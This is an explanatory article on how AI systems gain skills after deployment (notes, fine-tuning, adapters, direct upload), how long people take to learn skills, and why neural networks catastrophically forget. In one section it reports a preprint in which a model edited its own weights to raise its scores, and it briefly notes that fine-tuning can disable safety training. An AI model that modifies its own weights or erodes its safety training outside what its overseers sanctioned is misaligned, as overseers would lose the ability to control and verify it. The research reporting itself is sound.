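# How AI systems gain skills after deployment, by experience and by direct update, compared with how long people take to learn

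## What does it mean for an AI system to learn after deployment?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, gains most of its abilities during training. Its developer normally stops the training before deployment, when customers start to use the model. A person who takes a new job keeps improving for months or years, but the numbers that make up a deployed model are usually the same in week fifty as on the first day. The system around the model can still gain abilities. It can keep notes and reread them, its developer can train it further on records of its own work, or someone can install changes that another team made elsewhere. Researchers discuss much of this under the name continual learning, which means gaining new knowledge or skills over time while keeping the old ones.

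Suppose a company's accounts department starts using an AI assistant. The assistant reads supplier invoices, proposes a ledger code for each, and reconciles the bank statement with the books at the end of the month. It starts with broad knowledge of bookkeeping but none of this department's practices.

### Weights, loss and a single step of training

The model inside the assistant is a neural network, a very long calculation that turns input text into probabilities for the next token (a word or a piece of one). The result depends on stored numbers called weights, which are arranged in large tables called matrices. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* gives -0.180, -0.080 and 0.191 as examples, which mean almost nothing to a human reader. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights. Today's leading models have more than a trillion, according to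 *LoRA Without Regret*, a report on training experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For language models it is usually the average of −log P over the tokens of a text, where P is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. If the network gave "days" a probability of 0.25 in the sentence "payment is due within thirty days", the loss on that token is about 1.39 (with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.5 the loss is about 0.69, and at a probability of 1 it is zero.

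Gradient descent lowers the loss. For every weight w, the training software works out the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would rise if w rose slightly, and then moves w a small distance the other way:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here L is the loss, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. With a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.001, a weight of 0.191 becomes 0.189. Each step updates all the trainable weights at once, and a training run takes many thousands of steps. Because every task uses the same weights, a step that improves invoice coding can also make the model worse at an unrelated task. This is the cause of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material sharply reduces earlier abilities.

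*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides the training of a language model into pre-training, fine-tuning and alignment. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token in books, websites and academic papers, which total tens of trillions of tokens for the largest models. The assistant learns what an invoice is and how double-entry bookkeeping works at this stage. The pre-trained model can continue a text but is poor at following instructions.

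Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, specific set of data, usually requests paired with good responses. For the accounts assistant, the set might hold five thousand old invoices, each with the ledger code a clerk chose. Each training step uses the same arithmetic as in the original training.

In reinforcement learning, the network produces its own attempt instead of copying an example answer, and a person, a program or a second network scores it. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers use reinforcement learning in the alignment stage, with scores that reflect which answers people prefer, but a score can also come from checking the work, such as one point if the month's reconciliation balances and none if it does not. Thinking Machines estimates that a supervised example carries information in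 every token, while a reinforcement-learning attempt carries roughly one bit in total, which is about a thousand times less per token when attempts run to thousands of tokens. This is an order-of-magnitude argument, not a measurement, but it bears on how much experience a deployed system would need.

### Why developers freeze a released model

Some vendors promise not to change a model after releasing it. In the documentation page *Model IDs and versioning*, Claude's developer, Anthropic, commits to keeping the weights and configuration behind each model identifier fixed and to releasing any updated version under a new identifier. The promise does not cover the surrounding software, such as the safety classifiers and the code that picks tokens from the model's probabilities. Changes to that software occasionally cause small differences in behaviour even though the weights have not changed.

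Forgetting is one reason for the freeze. Another is the influence users would have over a model that updated itself on every piece of their feedback. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, malicious users could teach such a model racism, and well-meaning ones could gradually weaken its original training. A third reason, which the computer scientist Yejin Choi pointed out at Davos, is that if a model keeps learning in use, the safety tests it passed earlier may no longer be valid.

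Cost matters too, though some accounts exaggerate it. Transformer writes that to update a model, developers must retrain it on everything it had already learned plus the new material. Chen and colleagues agree that repeating pre-training is too expensive for frequent updates, but they also describe continuing pre-training on new text, either alone or mixed with some of the old. This costs far less, and its main risk is that the model may forget what it learned earlier.

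A model's weights are usually frozen after deployment, but researchers are working on models whose weights would not be. In October 2026 Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni of Google Research described a method with a scheduled "sleep" phase, in which a model stops taking input and moves what it learned during use into long-term weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* makes clear that this is published research and not a feature of a Google product.

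A frozen model loses what it learned in a conversation when the conversation ends. Say that on Monday a clerk tells the assistant that courier invoices from one supplier belong under marketing, not freight. The assistant codes them correctly for the rest of the conversation. Engineers call this in-context learning. The model does a task better because of material in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, while its weights stay the same. On Tuesday a new conversation starts with an empty window, and the assistant makes the old mistake again. Even during Monday's conversation, the customer's software has to send the whole conversation again with every request, because Anthropic's interface for programmers is stateless by default. When a chat product appears to remember a user from last month, it is using stored text that software has put back into the window.

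### Adapters

Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the weights, which leaves the developer with a second model as large as the first. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. Take one weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. Leave it fixed and add to it the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. The product BA has the same shape as W, and in practice a constant also scales BA. Gradient descent adjusts only the entries of B and A. B starts as all zeros, so the altered model initially behaves exactly like the original. The B and A matrices for all the weight matrices altered this way make up an adapter, a small set of added weights that engineers can attach or remove.

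A square matrix in GPT-3 of width 12,288 holds about 151 million numbers, while the two thin matrices with r = 4 hold 98,304 in total. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the matrices, so the saved file shrank by an even larger factor, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. To switch tasks, the software subtracts one BA and adds another. The accounts department could keep separate adapters for payables and payroll and use them with a single shared model.

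Thinking Machines compared adapters with full fine-tuning on models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The two performed equally well on small and medium-sized datasets, provided that the adapter covered more than the attention matrices, the only ones Hu and colleagues had adapted. Adapters fell behind once the data exceeded their capacity. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, they matched full fine-tuning even at r = 1. This fits the earlier point that reinforcement learning provides little information. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yields about 320,000 bits, and a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-weight model has about 3 million numbers in which to store them.

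### Three routes to a new ability

In the courier invoice example, the simplest remedy is a note. After the clerk's correction, the harness (the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions) saves a line in a file and puts it back in the context window before each later batch of invoices. This changes the file but not the weights, so the ability is lost if the line is deleted.

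Who learned something here depends on who wrote the note. In their August 2026 survey, *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues observe that a system gets better when people keep revising its rule file, but the people are doing the revising. They reserve the term "continual learning" for a system that updates itself by interacting with its surroundings. If the assistant wrote the note after its own mistake was corrected, the learner is the whole system, model and harness together, because the model alone would get the next courier invoice wrong.

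A second remedy is training on experience. The developer collects three months of the assistant's proposals and the clerks' corrections, then runs gradient descent on the full weights or on an adapter. This changes the model itself, so it can code courier invoices correctly with nothing about them in its context window. The model is the learner, although people still choose the data, start the run and decide whether to keep the result. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that this dependence on neatly packaged data is an unsolved problem, and that human-level learning would require a system to collect its own training data from new experience.

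The department could instead take an adapter that a sister company has already trained on its own courier invoices and load it overnight. This is called direct upload, which means installing weights or stored text made elsewhere so that the recipient gains an ability without learning it. The recipient's weights or files change, but the learning took place at the sister company. The most common kind of upload happens when a vendor releases a new model and its customers switch to it. People can't gain skills this way, since a colleague can explain the courier rule to a trainee but can't copy ten years of bookkeeping experience into them.

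Some recent work doesn't fit neatly into these routes. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), researchers at six US universities gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, a set of graded answers to practice problems, and a programming workspace with the training tools switched off. The model's best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model used experience, as training does, but without gradient descent. The preprint covers one family of models, five of the eight reported sessions ended with the edit withdrawn, and the newspaper found no independent replication. In a related experiment at MIT, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of a much smaller model. The smaller model took no part in the work, so for it the edit was plainly a direct upload.

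### When, where and how

Hou and colleagues sort the field by when learning happens, where the result is stored, and how the update is made. Learning can happen in pre-training, in the later training stages, or at inference time, while the system is in use. The result can be stored in the weights or in the harness, which they divide into memory, skills (saved scripts and other tools that the model can call) and protocols (standing instructions and rule files). The update can come from gradient descent on material supplied from outside, from gradient descent on outputs the model has just produced, or from a process without gradients, such as writing a note.

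Older research on continual learning had little need to define learning, because it assumed a separate training stage, storage in the weights, and gradient descent on supplied data. The quarterly retraining of the accounts assistant on clerks' corrections still fits that description. The assistant's courier note differs on all three counts, because it was written during use, is held in memory, and was made without gradients. The survey's one condition for learning at inference time is that something must persist. A model that spends ten extra minutes on a hard reconciliation may get a better answer, but it has not learned anything if the system is unchanged afterwards.

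Where a system stores what it learns affects how easily it can add that knowledge and how reliably it can use it later. Text in the context window is the quickest to supply and the first to be lost. Stored notes are easy to write and easy for people to inspect, but they help only if the harness retrieves the right one when it's needed. Weights take the most work to change and offer the most stable recall. Hou and colleagues give this as a qualitative ordering, without measurements. They also note that a capability can move from one place to another. For example, a method called SKILL0 builds up skills outside the model and later trains them into the weights.

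Researchers disagree about whether the outer layers count as learning. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, holds that scaling up existing systems will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. Hou and colleagues reply that notes and tools can serve the same function as learning but don't work by the same mechanism, and that a rule file written for one project is hard to reuse in another. The disagreement is partly over whether to judge a system by what it can do or by what has changed inside it.

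The three questions of when, where and how do not cover whose experience produced the update. Their answers could be identical for an adapter trained on the department's own invoices and one trained at the sister company, but the department's assistant learns from its own work only in the first case.

### Five stages, each with its own duration

Someone who says an AI system "learned bookkeeping overnight" may be counting only the hours a computer spent on gradient descent, while the year a clerk is said to need covers much more. Comparing the two requires separating five stages.

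Gathering experience comes first, and faster computers do not always shorten it. The department closes its books monthly, so scoring each close as pass or fail yields about twelve bits of information a year. A thousand copies of the assistant at a thousand companies would see a thousand closes a month, but most would provide no information about this department's habits. Faster hardware does speed up computing the update, which can be as brief as writing a note or as lengthy as a long training run. The self-editing experiment took a few hours on one graphics chip.

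Someone then has to test that courier invoices now go to the right account and that VAT returns, which the update wasn't meant to change, are still correct. A one-line note may get no test at all. Copying the update to every machine that needs it is trivial for a 35-megabyte adapter. Recipients of a direct upload don't have to gather the data or do the computing themselves, but the new ability may still not work on their own invoices.

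The last stage, practising with the update, is easy to overlook. A clerk who has just been told a rule applies it slowly at first and misses unusual cases. An assistant with a newly installed skill may also need to try it on real invoices before anyone finds out where it fails. Those attempts improve its later work only if something from them goes into a note or another round of training.

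## How long do people take to acquire a skill?

A clerk who has just heard the courier rule will apply it faster after a month of invoices, and faster still after a year. The time this takes depends on the skill and the standard the learner has to reach. Good records are rare because few schools train large numbers of adults to one fixed standard, but the US State Department has taught languages this way for about seventy years.

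The US Foreign Service Institute (FSI) lists the average time its students need to reach "Professional Working Proficiency", a score of 3 in both speaking and reading on a US government scale. In January 2021, the listed averages were 600 class hours for Danish, 750 for French, 900 for German, 1,100 for Russian or Hindi, and 2,200 for Arabic, Chinese, Japanese or Korean. All the courses run at 25 class hours a week, so Danish takes 24 weeks and Japanese takes 88. The US National Academies describe the teaching as intensive and full-time. Someone taking one two-hour class a week would need almost six years to complete 600 hours of Danish.

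The times vary with natural ability, the languages a student already speaks, and how close the new language is to English. FSI sorts languages into categories by that closeness. A Japanese course takes nearly four times as long as a Danish one largely because an English speaker can reuse much less of what they already know.

Professional training takes longer. A US doctor spends four years in medical school and then three to seven in residency. US aviation rules require at least 40 hours of flight time for a private pilot's certificate and normally 1,500 for an airline captain's. These are legal minimums with a safety margin, so they are weaker evidence of how long learning takes than FSI's averages.

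Even a narrow laboratory skill can take dozens of hours to learn. *Two case studies of very long-term retention* (Maxcey, Shiffrin and colleagues, 2021) describes how the psychologist Denis Cousineau trained himself in 1998 and 1999 to spot four unfamiliar symbols, circles with spokes, among four similar ones. His training took 74 one-hour sessions, which is close to the 100 hours of learning and practice that Anderson (1982) proposed as the minimum for reasonable proficiency in any significant cognitive skill.

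### What practice changes

In Anderson's theory, a learner starts with facts and has to interpret them at every step. A clerk, for example, recalls that courier invoices go under marketing, decides from the supplier's name whether it is a courier, and looks up the marketing code. With practice, the clerk turns these facts into if-then rules, so that the supplier's name leads directly to the code. A sequence of these rules then merges into one. The clerk then learns where the rule applies and where it doesn't, for instance when a courier company sends an invoice for storage.

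Something similar probably happened in Cousineau's search task. A beginner compares each symbol on the screen with each target, perhaps one spoke at a time. Earlier experiments by Shiffrin and others suggest that with training people learn to see each symbol as a unit and treat the four targets as one category, and that a target sometimes catches their attention before they look for it.

Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom proposed in 1981 that the resulting gain in speed follows the same curve in many tasks, including mirror tracing, making cigars and reading inverted text. They called it the power law of practice:

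$$T = B \times N^{-a}$$

T is the time one attempt takes, N is the number of attempts so far, B is the time the first attempt takes, and a sets how quickly the learner improves. Suppose the clerk needs 60 seconds to code the first invoice and a is 0.3. Since 10 to the power −0.3 is almost exactly 0.5, the time per invoice halves each time the number of invoices grows tenfold. The tenth invoice takes 30 seconds, the hundredth 15 and the thousandth 7.5. The first halving therefore takes nine more invoices, while the third takes nine hundred more.

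Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort objected in 2000 that this curve is partly a product of averaging, because most of the evidence combined many learners. When they fitted people one at a time, an exponential curve usually did better. On an exponential curve, each attempt removes the same share of the gap between the learner's current time and eventual best time. On a power law, that share shrinks with practice.

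Averaging people's learning curves can mislead. Suppose two clerks each start with 60 seconds of excess time per invoice. One halves it every ten invoices and the other every hundred. Their average excess falls by 28% over the first ten invoices but only 7% between the hundredth and the hundred-and-tenth, because by then the quick clerk has almost no excess left. Each clerk improves at a constant rate, but the average looks like a power law, with learning that keeps slowing down.

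Later work mostly supports the objection. In *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018), Evans and colleagues found that a delayed exponential fitted best in a clear majority of the task types they examined. On this curve, the learner improves slowly at first, perhaps while working out what to do, and then follows the exponential. All these curves show much larger gains early in practice than later. They differ after very long practice, and they describe only speed on a repeated task, which is one part of being good at a job.

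### Does practice explain who becomes an expert?

Anders Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer argued in *The Role of Deliberate Practice* (1993) that the hours that matter are those spent on exercises designed to improve performance, usually set by a teacher and followed by feedback. They asked violin students at a Berlin academy to estimate how much they had practised alone at each age. By 18, the best students had accumulated about 7,400 hours on average, the good ones 5,300, and those training to be music teachers 3,400. The popular "10,000-hour rule" comes from the best group's average at age 20, though not all of them had practised that much by then.

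Ericsson (2006) later contrasted this account with the traditional view that experience and innate talent produce experts. The distinction between experience and deliberate practice is useful because a clerk can process invoices for ten years without ever working on a weakness. But the violin data can't settle how much talent matters, because they rely on memory and because students who found the violin easy may have practised more for that reason.

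Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald pooled 88 studies in 2014 and found that deliberate practice was associated with 26% of the variation in performance in games such as chess, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and less than 1% in professions. Ericsson replied that many of the pooled studies had counted activities that were not deliberate practice, which is a serious problem for the professions, where few people keep practice logs. Nearly everyone in these studies had practised a good deal, so the small percentages are little evidence of what an accountant, for example, could do with no training.

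### How much can a person take in?

One possible bottleneck is the rate at which people can use information. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate this rate at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They count how many different actions a person could take in a given time and ignore variations that don't matter to the task. For example, a fast typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits a second. How hard the typist hits the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that the typist could produce on the order of 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and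 a choice among 1,000 is also about ten bits.

Memory contests come closer to learning. In 2018 the record holder in one event studied a shuffled deck of cards for 12.74 seconds and recalled the order after a five-minute wait. There are about 2 to the power 226 possible orders, so the rate was 18 bits a second. The record for memorising random binary digits over five minutes is 5 bits a second. Other activities on Zheng and Meister's list go as high as 50 bits a second, for recognising objects, so the figure of ten is best taken as an order of magnitude. The eye's light-sensitive cone cells alone can transmit over a billion bits a second, but the brain discards nearly all of them.

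*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, restates the figure as a rate of task-relevant information only, which leaves out anything else the brain takes in. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that unconscious processes such as walking could show much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Zheng and Meister give a partial answer, using an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes and the kittens' visual cortex adapted to the narrower range of angles. Going from 180 degrees of possible orientation to about 40 takes only two bits of information, however many hours the kittens saw stripes. This is a good argument about visual statistics, but it doesn't establish how many bits a toddler absorbs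 while learning to balance.

People retain less information than they take in. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, used measured rates of learning and forgetting, among other methods, to estimate that an adult's long-term memory holds about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Spread over seventy years of waking life, that is less than one bit a second. Zheng and Meister's upper limit is about thirty times higher, at just under 4 gigabytes, but it assumes that a person memorises at full speed for a hundred years without sleeping.

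Storage space does not seem to limit how quickly people learn. Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain's synapses, the connections between nerve cells, could hold up to 50 terabytes. In *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, Merkle warns that such estimates rely on poor measurements of the hardware and assume that every synapse contributes to memory. He prefers Landauer's method, which measures what people can recall. But even if the 50-terabyte figure is a hundred times too high, the brain has far more room than a lifetime of experience would fill.

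Slow intake can't be the whole explanation either. Landauer estimated that storing a word takes 30 to 50 bits. At 40 bits each, a vocabulary of 10,000 words takes 400,000 bits. A person taking in ten bits a second would absorb that in about eleven hours, but FSI courses in the easiest languages take at least 600 hours. Grammar and pronunciation account for some of the difference, but much of it must be time spent meeting the same words again and turning slow recall into fluent speech.

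### Learning between lessons

Some of the calendar time it takes to learn a skill passes when the learner isn't studying. New memories are fragile and become stable through consolidation, which continues for hours, days and sometimes years after the lesson. People also remember more when they spread the same hours of study over more days, which psychologists call the spacing effect. A 1978 study by Alan Baddeley and D. J. A. Longman compared training schedules for British postal workers who were learning to type. Those who trained for one hour a day needed fewer hours in total than those who trained for four, but they took more days to finish.

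Most of the postal workers on the one-hour schedule disliked it, and trainers often prefer quick results too. Schmidt and Bjork (1992) argued that training in schools, industry and the military relies on common assumptions about how and when to practise that are incomplete or wrong. Mixing tasks and giving feedback less often can make people perform worse during training but better on a later test. A bookkeeping course that drills one type of invoice until everyone is fast may therefore produce clerks who seem well trained when the course ends but make mistakes a month later.

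In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed an explanation for why the brain works this way. In their theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores new experiences quickly, sometimes after a single event. The neocortex, the brain's outer sheet, holds general knowledge and learns slowly. During sleep and quiet rest, the hippocampus reactivates recent experiences, and each reactivation slightly changes the connections in the neocortex. After enough reactivations, the neocortex can support the memory without the hippocampus. Some methods for training AI models use the same idea, called replay.

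"Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex" (1995) argues that the brain needs a slow learner as well as a fast one. The researchers used a simulated neural network that had already learned facts about birds and fish. When they taught it about penguins, which are birds but swim, in one concentrated block, it learned the new facts quickly but its knowledge of the other animals got worse. When they mixed penguins in among the familiar animals, it learned more slowly and kept what it knew. A brain with only a fast learner would lose older knowledge in the same way, so on this view slow learning protects that knowledge.

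Evidence from brain injuries partly fits the theory. In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could hardly form new memories of facts and events, though he kept many from his childhood. But Suzanne Corkin reported in 1968 that he still improved at motor tasks with practice. The hippocampus therefore matters much more for learning that an invoice belongs under marketing than for learning to type the code.

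The neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits existing knowledge. Dorothy Tse and colleagues trained rats for weeks to associate flavours of food with places in an arena. They reported in 2007 that rats which knew the layout could learn a new flavour and its place in one trial, and that the memory survived when the hippocampus was damaged two days later. Similarly, an experienced bookkeeper may learn a new company's rules quickly because they fit into a system the bookkeeper already understands.

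### Skills that people stop using

People forget too, although usually less abruptly than a network retrained on new material. In 1998, Winfred Arthur and colleagues pooled studies of skill decay and found almost no loss immediately after training. After more than a year without practice, performance had dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations, enough to put an average trainee below the level nine in ten had reached after training. Physical tasks held up better than cognitive ones. US aviation regulators plan for skill decay by requiring private pilots who carry passengers to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

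Forgetting also depends on how well someone learned the material and what kind of material it is. *Do Students Remember What They Learn in School?*, published by the American Federation of Teachers, reports that people rapidly forget course content they never return to, but that those who knew more at the start still know more years later. Former students of one psychology course forgot names faster than concepts, while their knowledge of research methods stayed at about the same level however long ago they had taken the course.

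A well-practised skill can last for decades. In 2021, after 22 years without practising, Cousineau went back to his spoked circles. His overall response times started at about the level of his twelfth search session and soon returned to his old best. Each extra symbol on the screen initially slowed him about as much as it had when he finished in 1999. He had to learn new symbols of the same design afresh. Maxcey and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence comes from one man, who co-wrote the paper and had occasionally seen the symbols while preparing publications. Still, his quick recovery suggests that some apparent forgetting is a failure to retrieve a memory that is still there, which would explain why refresher courses can be much shorter than the original training.

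People can't skip training by having a skill uploaded, as an AI system can. Two copies of an AI model have the same weights in the same positions, so a change to one fits the other exactly. Two people's synapses don't match up like this, and no instrument can read a skill out of one brain or write it into another. Current implants do much simpler things, such as decoding the handwriting a paralysed person imagines, at 90 characters a minute or about 1.5 bits a second. Zheng and Meister predict that even with a far better link, a healthy user would communicate at only roughly 10 bits a second. Children inherit the genes that build a brain but not their parents' skills, such as French or bookkeeping, which they have to be taught from the beginning.

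## Why do neural networks forget old skills when they learn new ones?

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on 17 "ones" facts, the single-digit sums that include a 1. Once the network answered them all correctly, they trained it on 17 "twos" facts alone and tested it on both sets after each round. Robert French reports in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999) that the score on the ones facts fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network could not answer any of them. In the early rounds the network even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

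In a 1959 experiment by Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the old pairs gradually. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task. After the same amount of new training, people still remembered about half the old pairs, while the network got almost none right. Changing the learning rate or the number of units in the network did not fix this, but training it on the old and new pairs together did.

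Modern networks can fail in the same way. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a 2-million-weight transformer, the type of network used in language models, on four tasks in sequence: addition, reversing digits, sorting digits, and a variant of addition. With ordinary training, its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as it learned the next.

### A network with two weights

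A network small enough to work through by hand shows the cause. It has two inputs and two weights, and its output is

$$y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Task A is to output 1 when the input is (1, 1), and task B is to output 0 when the input is (1, 0). Both weights start at 0. Training on A raises them equally, because both inputs are 1, and stops at (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 1. Training on B then changes only w₁, because the second input is 0, so w₂ has no effect on the output. Training stops at (0, 0.5). The output for B is now correct, but the output for A has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

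The network had room for both tasks, since the weights (0, 1) solve A and B exactly. Training on B alone missed that solution because nothing in B's loss depends on A. Going back and forth between the tasks gets there in the end:

| Training so far | w₁ | w₂ | Output on A (target 1) | Output on B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
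| A, B, A | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
| A, B, A, B | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

Each time training returns to A, the next round of B does half as much damage as the last. Training on both tasks in every step also leads to (0, 1).

How much one task disturbs another depends on how much their inputs overlap. If the loss is half the squared error, a training step on B with learning rate η changes A's output by

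$$\Delta y_A = -\eta\,(y_B - t_B)\,(x_A \cdot x_B)$$

Here t_B is B's target, and the last bracket is the dot product of the two inputs, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. For (1, 1) and (1, 0) the dot product is 1, so correcting B's output also changes A's. If B's input were (1, −1), the dot product would be zero and training on B would not change A's output.

Networks need some overlap to generalise, so removing all of it would be a mistake. A model that learns to code one courier's invoices can code another courier's correctly because both tasks use many of the same weights. French notes that the shared weights that let networks generalise also cause catastrophic forgetting, and that several early methods for reducing overlap made networks worse at handling new examples.

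Training a language model on a new task may change weights that an earlier task relies on, even though the model has billions of weights and might be expected to use different ones for each task. Liu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, estimated which weights in a 3-billion-weight Llama model mattered most for writing summaries and for completing code. The important weights overlapped little when they trained a separate copy of the model for each task, but overlapped more when they trained one copy on summaries and then on code. The greater overlap fits this explanation, but it doesn't prove that those weights caused the forgetting, and the ranking of weights is itself an estimate.

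### Measuring what a network has lost

A network must change its weights to learn, but if it changed them freely to fit each new example, it would learn quickly and lose much of what it knew. Researchers call this the trade-off between stability and plasticity (a network's remaining ability to learn new things). The brain may handle it by having both a fast and a slow learning system. Hou and colleagues describe the ideal for a single network as keeping the total loss low over every task so far, even though the old training data may no longer be available.

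The standard measure of forgetting takes the best accuracy a model ever had on an earlier task, subtracts its final accuracy on that task, and averages the result over tasks:

$$F = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left(\max_{j<K} a_{j,k} - a_{K,k}\right)$$

K is the number of tasks, and a_{j,k} is the accuracy on task k after training on task j. F leaves out the last task because no training follows it. Suppose a developer trains the accounts assistant on invoice coding, then bank reconciliation, then VAT returns. Its accuracy falls from a peak of 95% to a final 80% on invoice coding, and from 90% to 86% on bank reconciliation. F is the average of these 15-point and 4-point losses, or 9.5 points.

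Average accuracy can hide forgetting. If the assistant forgets ten suppliers' codes and learns ten others, its accuracy stays the same, but ten suppliers' invoices now go to the wrong account. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) therefore count the questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. They then subtract an estimate of how many of these correct answers were lucky guesses. For four-option questions with 80% accuracy before and after training, the estimate is about 1.3 questions in every hundred.

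### Do larger models forget more?

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, trained models of 1 to 7 billion weights on five tasks in a row, beginning with simplifying text and ending with writing headlines. Between tasks they tested general abilities that the training wasn't meant to change. For knowledge they used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. They reported the average percentage drop from the starting score, a different measure from F. In the BLOOMZ family of models, the drop on MMLU grew with size:

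| Weights (billions) | MMLU score before | MMLU score after | Average drop over the five stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 27.19% | 23.84% | 9.54% |
| 1.7 | 28.72% | 24.52% | 10.72% |
| 3 | 30.04% | 24.29% | 14.63% |
| 7.1 | 33.08% | 25.61% | 18.37% |

These results are weak evidence that size itself makes forgetting worse. The questions have four options, and all four models ended near the 25% expected from guessing, so the largest model lost more mainly because it started with a higher score. On reasoning tests, it also lost a larger share of its score than the smallest model did, but it still finished ahead, at 49% against 42%. Training history also affected forgetting. LLaMA-7B lost 34.57% on MMLU, while Alpaca, the same model after fine-tuning on a broad mix of instructions, lost 18.14%. Luo and colleagues tested only one order of tasks.

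Later experiments suggest the opposite. Marek and colleagues took models of different sizes that had reached the same loss in pre-training, trained each on new material until it reached the same loss there, and found that the larger models forgot less. This comparison is fairer because the models started equally good at predicting the old text and learned the new text equally well. However, most of the models were far smaller than the ones companies deploy.

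Harmon and colleagues looked at models closer to those in use. They used 12 public benchmarks to compare almost 30 models, including one with 32 billion weights, with their versions from before a later stage of training. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and larger models tended to forget less. But models trained for step-by-step reasoning lost a good deal of knowledge about culture, and one mathematics model got worse in many subjects. Differences in training probably explain part of the gap with Luo's results, since developers generally use large and varied datasets, while Luo trained on one narrow task at a time. The accounts assistant would be closer to Luo's case if its developer trained it only on courier invoices.

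### Knowledge that survives but goes unused

A model that gives a wrong answer may still have the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues found that a model trained further on programming might answer a question about a US president and then carry on writing code, which made the answer hard for the test software to find. Early network researchers checked for surviving knowledge by measuring how quickly a network relearned old material, a test that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus had used on himself in the nineteenth century. French reports that networks which seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly, although later work found that some forgetting was more complete.

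Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, ran a cleaner test using invented people with birthdays, universities and employers. They trained a model on statements about 100,000 of these people, then taught it to answer questions about them, and finally trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of this final stage, accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

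To test whether the facts had survived, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained the model on questions about half of the original facts and tested it on the other half. The retraining data could not reveal the test answers, because one invented person's birthday can't be worked out from another's. If the model had lost the tested facts, it would have scored close to zero. It scored nearly 100% at the point where its ordinary accuracy had collapsed, and 96% at the end of the final stage. The researchers call this spurious forgetting. In their account, the model keeps the knowledge but loses "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the question. Fine-tuning can disable a model's safety training in a similarly recoverable way.

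Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how facts can become hidden and then reappear. Suppose a developer trains the assistant on hundreds of courier invoices, all coded to marketing. The prompts look much alike, so the overlap term in the two-weight example is large for every pair of invoices, old and new. Because the answers are also all the same, each step at first shifts the network's internal numbers for every invoice in the same direction, towards marketing. The numbers that distinguish a stationery invoice from an electricity bill are still there, but the shift outweighs them, so the assistant codes both to marketing.

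The shift can reverse because transformers use normalisation, which rescales the internal numbers to a fixed overall size. When the part common to all items grows, the part specific to each item has to shrink. This does no harm while the network is still guessing about the new items. Once it has learned them one by one, it needs the item-specific part, so further training reduces the shift and the old answers return, even without old examples in the training data. Meanwhile, small changes to individual facts accumulate and slowly erase those facts for good.

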